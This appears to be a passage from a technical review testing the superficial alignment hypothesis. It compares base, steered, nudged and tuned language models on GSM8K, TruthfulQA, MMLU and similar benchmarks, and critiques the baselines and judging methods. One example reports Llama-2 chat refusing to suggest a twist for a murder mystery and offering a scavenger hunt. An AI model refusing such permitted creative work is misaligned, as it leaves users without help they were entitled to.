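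On GSM8K, steering also recovered less for the larger model, closing 77 per cent of the gap at 13 billion parameters and 53 per cent at 70 billion. Going from the smaller base model to the larger one added 5.6 points to the steered score but 19.4 points to the tuned score. Recovery on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell similarly, from 82 to 65 per cent. Both tests are scored on whether the answer is correct, regardless of its style.

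On open TruthfulQA, where steering's recovery figure is 121 per cent, the steered 70-billion-parameter model gave true answers 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 for the tuned model, and was only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. But the tuned model led by nine points on the multiple-choice format, which uses the same questions, and a model that had kept more of its knowledge should presumably have done better there too. The open result may be due more to the way the steered model answered, for instance by challenging a false premise without claiming much else.

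### Starting from the guide

The chat model that guides a large base model can also be used alone, so its own performance is a baseline for steering. By the same formula, the guide alone closes 76 per cent of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its tuned version, while steering closes 87 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the guide alone closes 87 per cent and steering closes 92 per cent. Most of the gap that steering closes can therefore be closed without the large model.

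A stricter calculation takes the guide's score as zero:

$$\frac{\text{steered} - \text{guide}}{\text{tuned} - \text{guide}}$$

On GSM8K, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 28.8 points higher than the smaller guide, and the frozen base model supplied 9.0 of those points, or 31 per cent. It supplied 27 per cent of the gap on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 70 per cent on AlpacaFarm.

The AlpacaFarm figure is imprecise. The tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter models differ by only 7.9 points on that test, and with 805 questions each win rate has a standard error of roughly one point. At 13 billion parameters the share recovered was only 19 per cent, based on a 0.9-point difference between the steered model and the guide. On ToxiGen the guide's score is already perfect, so there is no room for steering to improve on it. The formula also gives no meaningful share on open TruthfulQA, because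 the larger tuned models did worse than the guide.

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts high figures by either method, because a small guide should be able to supply the style while the large base model supplies the arithmetic. A share of 31 per cent counts against that prediction only if the steered model showed all the arithmetic its frozen weights could do.

### What the base model scores with examples

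Liu and colleagues tested every model zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, because Llama-2 chat models struggled to follow the format of such examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage. On AlpacaFarm, a base model received only the request, with nothing to indicate that an answer should come next. On GSM8K the prompt ended with "Answer:", but the base model could still reply with a bare number. For a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, the 13-billion-parameter base model answered "$16" and showed no working. Once steered, it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer of $18.

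The scoring rule may have lowered the base scores further. The GSM8K evaluation used no special stopping point and took the last number in up to 512 tokens of output as the answer. A base model that solved the problem and then started a new one would usually have received no credit.

*Llama 2* reports that the same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 56.8 per cent on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. That is higher than its zero-shot score of 9.6, the steered model's 32.0 and the tuned model's 51.8. If this few-shot score were the baseline, there would be no gap for steering to close.

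The two sets of scores come from different laboratories, which may have used different prompts and rules for extracting answers, so the base model's five-point lead over the tuned model means little. But the 47-point difference between the two base scores shows that the zero-shot score greatly understated the untuned model's arithmetic ability. The eight examples must have helped by showing the model that it should write out its steps, but they can hardly have taught arithmetic to a model that lacked it.

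The frozen model could do better arithmetic than it did under steering, so the shortfall on GSM8K is stronger evidence that the guide was poor at eliciting arithmetic than that direct tuning taught the model arithmetic. For example, the offset may have passed on the small model's confidence in wrong calculations.

The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a well-chosen prompt can bring a base model surprisingly close to an instruction-tuned one. They object on practical grounds that such prompts are long, so they take more computing time and leave less room for the response. A zero-shot base model may be the right comparison for someone choosing a product, but using it to measure what tuning taught means counting every failure to understand the prompt as missing ability.

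### Facts from pretraining, helpfulness from tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning for a different kind of test, in which they varied the scale of pretraining and the scale of tuning separately. They compared four systems in each of three model families:

- the small tuned model
- the large tuned model
- the large base model with the effect of small-scale tuning (up-scaling)
- the small base model with the effect of large-scale tuning (down-scaling)

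The families were Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. Every system answered 256 everyday requests from an Anthropic dialogue dataset and 256 questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and measured helpfulness by estimating how likely a critical user would be to find each answer satisfactory. Mitchell and colleagues rescaled the results so that the small tuned model scored zero and the large tuned model scored one. The stricter calculation for proxy-tuning also uses the small tuned model as its zero point.

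Up-scaling achieved nearly 70 per cent of the improvement in factuality, averaged over the families and both sets of prompts. It improved helpfulness by less, whereas down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. The factuality result fits the hypothesis well, because a small model's tuning was enough to make use of much of the large base model's knowledge. The zero-shot problem does not arise here, since the comparison does not involve an unsteered base model.

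Helpfulness depended more on the scale of tuning than on the scale of pretraining, which is harder to reconcile with the superficial alignment hypothesis. If tuning only selected a format, a 7-billion-parameter model should be able to learn that format and pass it on, and tuning a model ten or more times larger should make little difference. Larger models might learn a better style from tuning, including how much detail to give. Or helpfulness may include abilities that the small model could not acquire from its tuning, such as working out what a user means by a confused question. GPT-4's estimate of user satisfaction can't distinguish between these explanations.

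The Llama-1 comparison also has a flaw. Its tuned models came from the Vicuna series, which had no 65-billion-parameter version, so Mitchell and colleagues compared a steered 65-billion-parameter base model with a 33-billion-parameter tuned model. This could have made up-scaling look more effective than it was in one of the three families.

The findings also depend on GPT-4's judgement. To check how well it spots errors, Mitchell and colleagues collected human labels for 100 answers from another Falcon model, which they chose because about half of its answers contained a mistake. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on whether an answer contained any error in only 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected if both had flagged half of the answers at random.

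Mitchell and colleagues carefully examined 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77 per cent, with a standard error of 7.8 points. They concluded that GPT-4 was considerably more accurate than crowd workers with limited time. If that rate held for all the disagreements, GPT-4 would have been wrong on at least 9 per cent of the answers, and on more if it and the human labels were sometimes both mistaken. Random mistakes would only obscure a difference between two systems, but a consistent bias, such as leniency towards confident prose, could create one, and a check based on a single model's answers would not reveal it. Mitchell and colleagues did no new human check of GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness, relying instead on earlier studies that had found it a reasonable judge.

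### Newer models

The Llama-2 results date from when base models were much weaker. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a GSM8K score of 93.1 per cent for Alibaba's base model Qwen-2.5-32B and 95.7 per cent for a version tuned by reinforcement learning. That gap is less than three points, compared with 42 for Llama-2, so researchers have had to move to harder problems to see a clear difference.

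Some later uses of proxy-tuning don't bear on the hypothesis. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses it as a baseline on 11 short-answer datasets, where it averages between 82 and 87 per cent across four pairs of models. But at least two of the four large models had already been tuned, and most of the datasets cover narrow tasks such as judging sentiment or grammar.

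A better test comes from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, in which a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 guide steers the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The scores, again in per cent, are:

| | Base model | Guide | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, with five examples | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

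On AlpacaEval 2, the steered model matched its guide, so a base model eight times larger added nothing measurable to how well it followed instructions. On the other two tests, the steered model beat the guide by more than 24 points. Mitchell and colleagues similarly found that helpfulness depended on the tuning and correctness on the base model. These results are also stronger evidence than those from Llama-2 chat, where the steered models beat their guide by at most nine points.

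The GSM8K result also addresses part of the baseline problem. The base model had five worked examples and steering still added 21 points, so a guide can sometimes bring out more than examples of the format do. The MMLU gain over the base model is less impressive because the base model had no examples and scored 27.8 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Even the older Llama-2 7B base model scored 45.3 per cent with five examples, according to *Llama 2*.

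The experiment did not include a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) reports a GSM8K score of 84.1 per cent for Meta's tuned version. Steering closed about three quarters of the gap to that score, measured from either the base model or the guide. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differed and the guide had received different tuning from Meta's.

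Ouyang and colleagues did make the full comparison, using the proxy-tuning formula at a strength of 1. Their guides were trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rather than on chat data. The results below are for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 base model steered by a 14-billion-parameter guide. The last two columns give the share of the gap to the tuned model that steering closed, measured first from the base model's score and then from the guide's.

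| | Base | Guide | Steered | Tuned | From base | From guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% | 81% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% | 30% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% | 60% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% | 143% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% | 30% |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% | 64% |

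Measured from the base model, steering closes an average of 84.8 per cent of the gap to the tuned model, close to the Llama-2 figure. The guide alone would close about 65 per cent. Several of the shares measured from the guide are based on differences of only one or two points, so they are individually unreliable. The gap is wider on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, where steering supplied 3.9 of the 13.2 points between the guide and the tuned model. The base scores are less reliable than the others because they come from a single greedy run, while the rest are averages of 32 sampled runs. AIME has 30 problems, so a score of 3.3 per cent is one correct answer.

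Recovery depended heavily on the size of the guide. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, average recovery fell to 63.4 per cent. On AIME, the model steered by this guide scored 16.4 per cent, barely above the guide's own 15.6, while the tuned model scored 27.6. A 1.5-billion-parameter guide closed only about 27 per cent of the gap on average. The published recovery rate of 84.1 per cent for this smaller guide on Minerva does not match the scores, which give 33 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues attribute some of the drop in recovery to a mismatch between the prompts used in steering and those used to train the smallest guide.

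Steering was less effective on Llama-3.1-70B than on Qwen. An 8-billion-parameter guide raised Llama's GSM8K score from 56.1 to 82.2 per cent but its MATH500 score only from 26.2 to 33.1. Meta's tuned version scored 94.9 and 62.6 on these tests in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, though again after different tuning. The guide had been trained on problems from the same two sources, which Ouyang and colleagues think is probably why these scores improved more than those on four other mathematics tests. In the 2026 experiments in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, steering also worked better on Qwen base models than on Llama ones. How much steering recovers seems to depend on the guide and on what a model family's pretraining left for tuning to do.

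## Which tokens does alignment change most?

Lin and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions token by token, which reveals differences in wording that benchmark scores do not show. On average, at least 92 per cent of the tokens in a tuned model's answers were among the base model's three most probable choices at the same position. Most of the other tokens seemed to them to be stylistic, such as greetings, connecting words and safety warnings. They concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant.

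### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

The method has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt by greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model reads the prompt and everything the tuned model has written up to that point.
3. The base model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the experimenter ranks the tokens from most to least probable.
4. The experimenter looks up the token that the tuned model actually chose. Its place in the ranking is its base rank.

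A token with a base rank of 1 is unshifted, a rank of 2 or 3 makes it marginal, and any lower place makes it shifted. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, 200 of which tried to elicit harmful answers, and three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models:

| Base model | Tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Llama-2 chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2 | Vicuna v1.5 | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
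| Mistral | Mistral Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

Llama-2 chat was trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the other two models received only supervised fine-tuning. At these rates, a 200-token answer from Llama-2 chat would contain about 16 shifted tokens. *Nudging* (2024) applies the same cut-off to models of up to 70 billion parameters and reports that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain.

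When asked for the smallest breed of dog, Llama-2 chat named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length. Most of these factual words were unshifted. The shifted tokens in the model's answers included "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot" and "Rem", the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder.

The end-of-text token topped the list of frequently shifted tokens for all three pairs. Base models often keep writing after they answer, for instance by inventing further questions, so tuning plausibly teaches them when to stop. One of Hewitt and colleagues' three handwritten rules had the same purpose. The prompt may exaggerate this effect because it opened the base model's answer with three backquotes, so the base model probably predicted closing backquotes before the end of the text.

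The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tokens the tuned model chose had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions. The base model's probability for those tokens kept rising through the answer and came close to 1 near the end, while the KL divergence between the two models fell.

Base rank is a coarse measure. In the example about the capital of France, "The" is the base model's second choice and so counts as marginal, but greedy decoding would produce "What" instead. A marginal token can therefore determine whether the model answers at all. Counting marginal tokens as differences raises the share of tokens that differ between Llama-2 and its chat version from 7.8 to 22.3 per cent.

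The two models also received different prompts. Llama-2 chat's prompt used its official format, with a system message that contained instructions to be respectful, honest and "socially unbiased", while the base model's prompt used a plain template without that message. Some of the shift may come from the message, which would make tuning appear to change more than it did. For example, the shifted tokens for Llama-2 chat include "responsible" and "soci", which could be the start of "socially".

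### The effect of a shared prefix

Having the base model always continue the tuned model's text has the opposite effect, because the base model's own choices never influence what follows. If the base model would have opened with a question, the method records one disagreement, keeps the tuned model's token and moves on to the next position. On its own, the base model would have produced a different text from that point.

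The shared prefix also makes many tokens easy to predict. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Llama-2 chat is asked who created Superman. By the 27th token, its answer contains both creators' names and has reached the words "two American comic book". Llama-2 chat then gives "artists" a probability of 48 per cent and "writers" 45 per cent, while the base model gives "artists" 13 per cent and "writers" 58 per cent. Almost any competent model would predict one of these words here, whether or not it could have named the creators.

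Other tokens in the answer complete a word. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "Siegel" into "Sie" and "gel", and "Shuster" into "Sh" and "uster". The base model would probably have predicted the second piece of each name however the model was tuned. The 77.7 per cent agreement would be easier to interpret next to a baseline, such as the agreement between two separately trained base models.

The trend over position has at least two explanations. Tuning may matter most for the opening of an answer, as Lin and colleagues believe. Or tuning may matter throughout, but the growing prefix shows the base model what kind of text to continue. In either case, the base model's most probable next token was "Chihuahua". The method is therefore better evidence about where an answer's facts come from than about how much tuning changed.

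### URIAL and the base model's own answers

Prompting avoids the shared prefix because the base model writes the whole answer. Building on their token analysis, Lin and colleagues designed a prompt called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It puts a system message and three fixed examples, 1,011 tokens in total, before the user's request. Two of the example answers greet the user, give a detailed numbered list and offer further help. The third politely declines to explain how to torture a friend who stole some money.

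GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated their safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three ordinary examples, without URIAL's system message or restyled answers, brought Llama-2 7B's score only to 3.18. The difference from URIAL cannot be attributed to style alone, because URIAL's prompt also includes instructions on what to refuse and an example of a refusal. Safety rose the most, from 1.97 to 4.29, but helpfulness also rose, from 3.32 to 4.22.

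In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that URIAL did worse than instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established test for chat models, especially with more capable base models. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, had found URIAL most competitive with stronger base models. Zhao and colleagues also found that decoding settings were crucial, so URIAL's success may depend on how the decoder picks tokens as well as on the prompt.

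*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) also compares whole answers. When the prompt included examples and rough hints about content, base models produced answers as similar to a tuned model's as the tuned model's answers were to one another. The paper presents this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. However, the hints supplied some of the content, so the result is stronger evidence that a base model can write such answers than that it would choose the same content unaided. The paper also found that a tuned model's single long response includes information that a base model spreads over several responses, so tuning had apparently changed how much an answer covers as well as how it sounds.

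### From few tokens to little change

A small share of shifted tokens does not establish that tuning changed the model only a little. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Suppose a tuned model writes a 200-token answer and the base model gives each token a probability of 0.9. Every token is then unshifted, so a greedy base model would reproduce the answer exactly. But a base model that samples would produce it with probability $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion.

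Any model that samples gives a long text a low probability, so the tuned model's probability for this answer matters too. If the tuned model gave each token a probability of 0.95, it would be about 50,000 times as likely as the base model to write this answer, yet the two models would still agree perfectly by this method's measure.

The calculation covers only one wording of the answer. Many others might serve the user equally well, so the base model's chance of giving some good answer could be far higher. The example shows that a count of shifted tokens is a poor measure of change, but it doesn't show that the change is large.

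Even a single token can make a large difference. If two models agree exactly on 199 tokens but give the remaining one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, one model is 900 times as likely as the other to write the answer. The token may also determine what the rest of the answer contains:

- **Refusal.** Asked for a twist in a murder mystery, Llama-2 70B chat began "I cannot suggest" and proposed a scavenger hunt instead. The base model with URIAL listed ten twists.
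- **Facts.** Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral Instruct began with "No", which was wrong. The base model with URIAL began with "Yes" and correctly named Meta.
- **Reasoning.** On the GSM8K problem about duck eggs, the base model's wrong answer began with a dollar sign, and the steered model's correct one began with the seller's name, "Janet".

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of one token, because the models also differed in their prompts, tuning or steering. But an answer that begins with "No" is unlikely to then explain that the company is now called Meta.

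A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that if changing one token is enough to get a good answer, the base model must already have had the ability. This reply fits the duck-egg problem well, but it is less convincing when the token is itself the answer, like "No", or when choosing it requires judging whether a request is harmful.

Mitchell and colleagues also found large differences at only a few positions, but they compared the guide with the steered model, not a base model with its tuned version. Their differences therefore show where the large base model changed the guide's predictions. They measured them with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions with no overlap.

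In the France example, the steered model's distance is 0.08 from the guide and 0.42 from the large base model. Tuning can therefore have a large effect even when the kind of distance Mitchell and colleagues measured is small. They also illustrated the pattern with only one answer.

Training meant to add knowledge can also shift few tokens. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the method of Lin and colleagues to models before and after continual pretraining (further pretraining on text from a particular field). It describes the disruption to the token distribution as minimal and the "knowledge injection" as highly effective. If both are right, a small shift alone doesn't show that a model learned no new facts. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning, but describes those shifts as selective corrections to reasoning.

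### Who decides that a token is stylistic?

Lin and colleagues support the label "stylistic" with examples and lists of frequently shifted tokens. Such lists overrepresent stylistic tokens, because words like "However" recur across subjects, while names, dates and quantities vary from one answer to the next. Tuning could change a different fact in each of a hundred answers, and none of those facts would appear on the list. Even so, the lists include "programming", "truth" and "ethical", which are hard to classify without seeing the sentences they came from. The choice of prompts also affects which tokens shift often, since a fifth of the prompts invited harmful answers and so gave the models many occasions to refuse.

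*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures style more objectively than judging words by eye. It scores whole texts along six dimensions and compares the output of base and tuned models with human writing. However, a difference in style scores would not show that the facts and claims had stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues faced the same problem when they analysed proxy-tuning. They had the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model and its steered version predict each token in the steered model's answers. At each position, they took the steered model's top token and subtracted its probability under the base model from its probability under the steered model. For TruthfulQA, they ranked words that occurred at least 100 times by their average increase. This threshold again favours general-purpose words over names and figures.

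The ten most promoted words included "Here", "While" and "common", which they call stylistic. Their usual contexts suggest that some did more:

| Word | Most common context |
|---|---|
| Here | "Here are some of" |
| While | "While some people may" |
| There | "There is no scientific" |
| common | "is a common myth" |
| provide | "I cannot provide" |

The word "common" can help mark a claim as false, as in "is a common myth", though a list of words doesn't show this. Steering also raised the share of true answers from 56.9 to 90.5 per cent. The share of informative answers barely changed, from 90.7 to 91.4 per cent, so a simple increase in refusals cannot explain the gain. Answers containing the promoted words often made different claims from the base model's.

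Steering may only have made the opening "There is no scientific" more likely, without teaching the model new facts. The base model may already have been able to continue that opening with a sound explanation. This is consistent with the hypothesis if "style" includes a preference for debunking myths over repeating them, but the hypothesis rules out less as more choices about what to assert are counted as style.

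Liu and colleagues looked at the equations in the steered model's solutions to GSM8K problems. The left side of an equation such as 16 − 3 = 13 shows which numbers the model combines and how, while the right side has only one correct value. Steering raised the probability of the token the steered model chose by an average of 0.131 on the left side and 0.056 on the right, a statistically significant difference. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that steering contributes more to formulating reasoning steps than to stating facts.

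Another possible explanation for the gap is that the base model probably already gives "13" a high probability after "16 − 3 =", which leaves little room for an increase. The left side of the equation can vary more in its numbers, their order and how they are written, so the base model's probabilities there are likely to be lower and can rise further. A rise also does not show that the reasoning was sound, as the steered model solved only 26.4 per cent of the problems.

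Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly influences "reasoning and style" and does not add to the model's knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the same result consistent with evidence that alignment mainly affects style, without mentioning reasoning. The difference matters because the hypothesis holds that abilities, as well as knowledge, come from pretraining. If tuning taught the model to decide which numbers to subtract in a math problem, for example, it taught more than style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, accepting that much of what alignment changes is stylistic but arguing that reasoning may be less superficial.

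The hypothesis still holds if the base model could already set up the equations and tuning only made it do so more often. The larger base model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, scored 56.8 per cent when given worked examples, which suggests that it already could. The token analysis cannot show whether tuning taught the ability or brought out an existing one, because either would raise the tokens' probabilities.

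## How few tokens must a tuned model supply?

If base and tuned models disagree at only a few positions in an answer, the tuned model may need to supply only the words at those positions. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh tested this by having a large base model write most of each answer while a small tuned model inserted a word wherever the base model gave no next word a high probability. The small model usually wrote about a tenth of the text. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the combination scored close to the large model's tuned version or slightly above it, though much of that success depends on a few unusual tasks.

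### The nudging procedure

The method has one main setting, a threshold for the base model's confidence. The decoder builds an answer as follows:

1. The base model reads the prompt and the text so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. If the most probable token reaches the threshold, the decoder keeps it and returns to step 1.
3. If no token reaches the threshold, the guide reads the same text and drafts the next 16 tokens.
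4. The decoder keeps the first word of the draft and discards the rest, and the base model resumes from there.
5. If the guide's draft ends the answer, the decoder keeps the whole draft and stops.

Keeping a whole word avoids a problem that Fei and colleagues found with single tokens. The Llama-2 guide often opened with "Sure", which the base model completed as "Surely", usually leading to a worse answer. Using whole words also lets models with different tokenizers work together, which basic proxy-tuning cannot do. Because of the stopping rule, the guide may write the last few words of an answer, including the final number that is graded on GSM8K.

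In one of the paper's examples, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a school basketball team, the coach calls back 26 of them, and the question is how many missed out. The Llama-2 70B base model answers 21, with no working. When Llama-2 13B chat guides it, the guide supplies the opening words "Sure, I'd", and the base model continues with "love to help you with that" but then writes that it isn't sure it understands. The guide adds "So, let's", after which the base model works through the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17. The guide's words introduce an explanation but contain no arithmetic.

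Nudging cannot correct a base model that gives a wrong token a high probability. In the example about the capital of France, the base model gave "What" a probability of 0.67. That is above the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 that Fei and colleagues used on the benchmarks, so the decoder would have kept "What" without using the guide. Proxy-tuning would have changed it to "The".

### Uncertainty as a signal

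The method therefore assumes that base models are unsure where tuning would change their choice. To check this, Fei and colleagues compared large base models with their tuned versions on 200 questions from each of three datasets. When the Llama-2 70B base model's top choice on GSM8K had a probability below 0.1, the tuned model chose a different token more than 90 per cent of the time. The top choice had a probability below 0.5 at only about 11 per cent of all positions, but these included over 80 per cent of the positions where tuning changed the token.

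A small guide must also choose suitable words at these positions. The table gives the percentage of the large tuned model's shifted tokens that were among the small tuned model's three most probable choices. Just-eval-instruct is Lin and colleagues' collection of open-ended requests.

| Tuned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Just-eval-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 70B | 82.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
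| Gemma-2, 2B and 27B | 87.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0 | 42.7 | 46.9 |

These figures overstate how similar the small models are to the large ones, because they count the guide's top three choices, while nudging uses only the first. Even with three choices counted, the small OLMo model missed the large one's choice more than half the time. Yet OLMo had the best benchmark results relative to its directly tuned version, so a guide can evidently be useful without closely imitating the large tuned model.

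Uncertainty can also have causes unrelated to style. A base model may be uncertain because many openings would suit the answer, or because it hasn't learned a date. Nudging takes tokens from the small tuned model in both cases, so that model may supply the date even though it has probably learned fewer facts.

### Scores on 11 benchmarks

The benchmarks cover arithmetic word problems, common-sense questions, symbolic puzzles and academic knowledge. None of the prompts included worked examples. The average scores, in per cent, were:

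| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudged | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B, 7B guide | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 105% |
| Gemma-2 27B, 2B guide | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 93% |
| OLMo 7B, 1B guide | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 115% |

All three nudged models beat their guides by at least nine points on average, so the base models contributed a good deal. Nudged Llama-2 and OLMo also beat their directly tuned counterparts, but each lead depends on one or two tasks. Without the two symbolic puzzles, tuned Llama-2 would lead by 61.6 to 60.0. Without MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, tuned OLMo would lead by 39.8 to 37.8. The nudged OLMo model scored 71.1 per cent on MultiArith, while the base model, guide and tuned model all scored between 32 and 35.

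Arithmetic scoring counts only the last number in an answer and ignores the working. In one problem, Emily has 41 seeds, plants 29 in a big garden and puts 4 in each small garden. Nudged OLMo equated 29/41 with 7/8, produced several contradictory totals and finally divided 24 by 7 to get 3 small gardens. Three happens to be correct, so the answer gets full credit despite showing no grasp of the problem.

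The most striking result in the paper comes from a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of the words in a list. Gemma-2 27B alone succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time and its guide 4.7 per cent, but together they reached 86.0 per cent, above the directly tuned model's 82.0. The guide seems unlikely to have supplied the letters. The base model could do much of the task without it, scoring 62.0 per cent when given Lin and colleagues' three-example prompt.

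The Gemma-2 guide's score of 4.7 per cent may understate its ability, however. On the same puzzle, Llama-3 70B Instruct scored only 2.7 per cent because it wrote the letters as capitals, and 94 per cent when Fei and colleagues ignored capitalization. The guide may have lost marks for a similar reason.

The other puzzle asks which way up a coin lies after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. The large tuned models tended to reply that both sides were equally likely. Llama-2 scored 38.3 per cent and Gemma-2 scored 11.3, and nudging raised these scores to 57.4 and 42.7. Guessing heads or tails would score about 50, so the nudged models seem to misread the question less often but still answer it poorly.

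The zero-shot baseline problem is severe for Gemma-2. The base model scored 17.7 per cent on MMLU, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. When asked which of four people was an entrepreneur, it added dozens of names to the options, starting with Richard Branson and Steve Jobs. A large part of Nudging's 58-point average gain on Gemma-2 therefore comes from simply getting the model to answer.

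Fei and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two families. This may have inflated the scores, but probably only slightly, because performance on three of the benchmarks stayed strong at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

### How much is a tenth of the text?

The guide's share of tokens varied with the model and the task. On the open-ended requests in just-eval-instruct, it supplied 5.5 per cent of the tokens for Gemma-2, 15.7 for Llama-2 and 17.9 for OLMo, or about 11, 31 and 36 tokens in a 200-token answer. Most of the guide's tokens were formatting marks or transitions such as "Great", "Here" and "1.", while the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. Fei and colleagues conclude that alignment and core capabilities are largely separable.

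The guide adds words only where the base model gives no token a high probability, so each added word influences the answer more than an average word does. At a threshold of 0.4, the base model gives the first token of every inserted word a probability below 40 per cent. The chance that it would sample the same ten words is therefore at most $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500. This bound applies only to those exact words, and the base model may reach a good answer more often using others.

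### Changing the guide

A guide from another model family is a useful test because it can be much worse at a task than the model it steers. Fei and colleagues used two such guides to nudge the Gemma-2 27B base model, which scored 6.7 per cent on GSM8K and 17.7 per cent on MMLU without a guide. The table also includes the Gemma-2 guide from the main experiment.

| Guide | GSM8K, guide alone | GSM8K, nudged | MMLU, guide alone | MMLU, nudged |
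|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B Instruct | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

With the Llama-2 guide, the nudged model solved about two-thirds of the GSM8K problems, while the guide alone solved about a quarter. The nudged model also outscored Llama-2 70B chat, a tuned model ten times the guide's size, on both tests. The guide solved so few GSM8K problems alone that it is very unlikely to have supplied the arithmetic. The GSM8K result is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the averages over 11 benchmarks, where the guide was often fairly capable itself.

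The choice of guide mattered much more on GSM8K than on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. Nudged scores stayed within three points of one another on MMLU but ranged over 31 points on GSM8K, where the nudged model did better with guides that were better at arithmetic. The stronger guides may have been better at laying out a solution. They may also have chosen the right operation where the base model was unsure which one to use, in which case they supplied more than style.

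In a separate scaling study on Gemma-2, Fei and colleagues varied the sizes of the guide and the base model one at a time. Larger guides gave only marginal gains on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, whereas larger base models gave substantial ones. They take this as evidence that alignment adds only minor abilities. But even the smallest Gemma-2 guide solved 63.8 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so the study did not test what happens when the guide is weak at arithmetic. Guides from other families were weak at it, and the nudged model scored much lower with them. Ouyang and colleagues also found that guide size mattered a great deal when the guides had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

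### Prompting and proxy-tuning compared

Lin and colleagues' three-example prompt provides another comparison. For Llama-2 70B, the scores were:

| | Base model with prompt | Nudged | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.3 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.2 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Coin puzzle | 9.2 | 57.4 | 38.3 |
| Last-letter puzzle | 8.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

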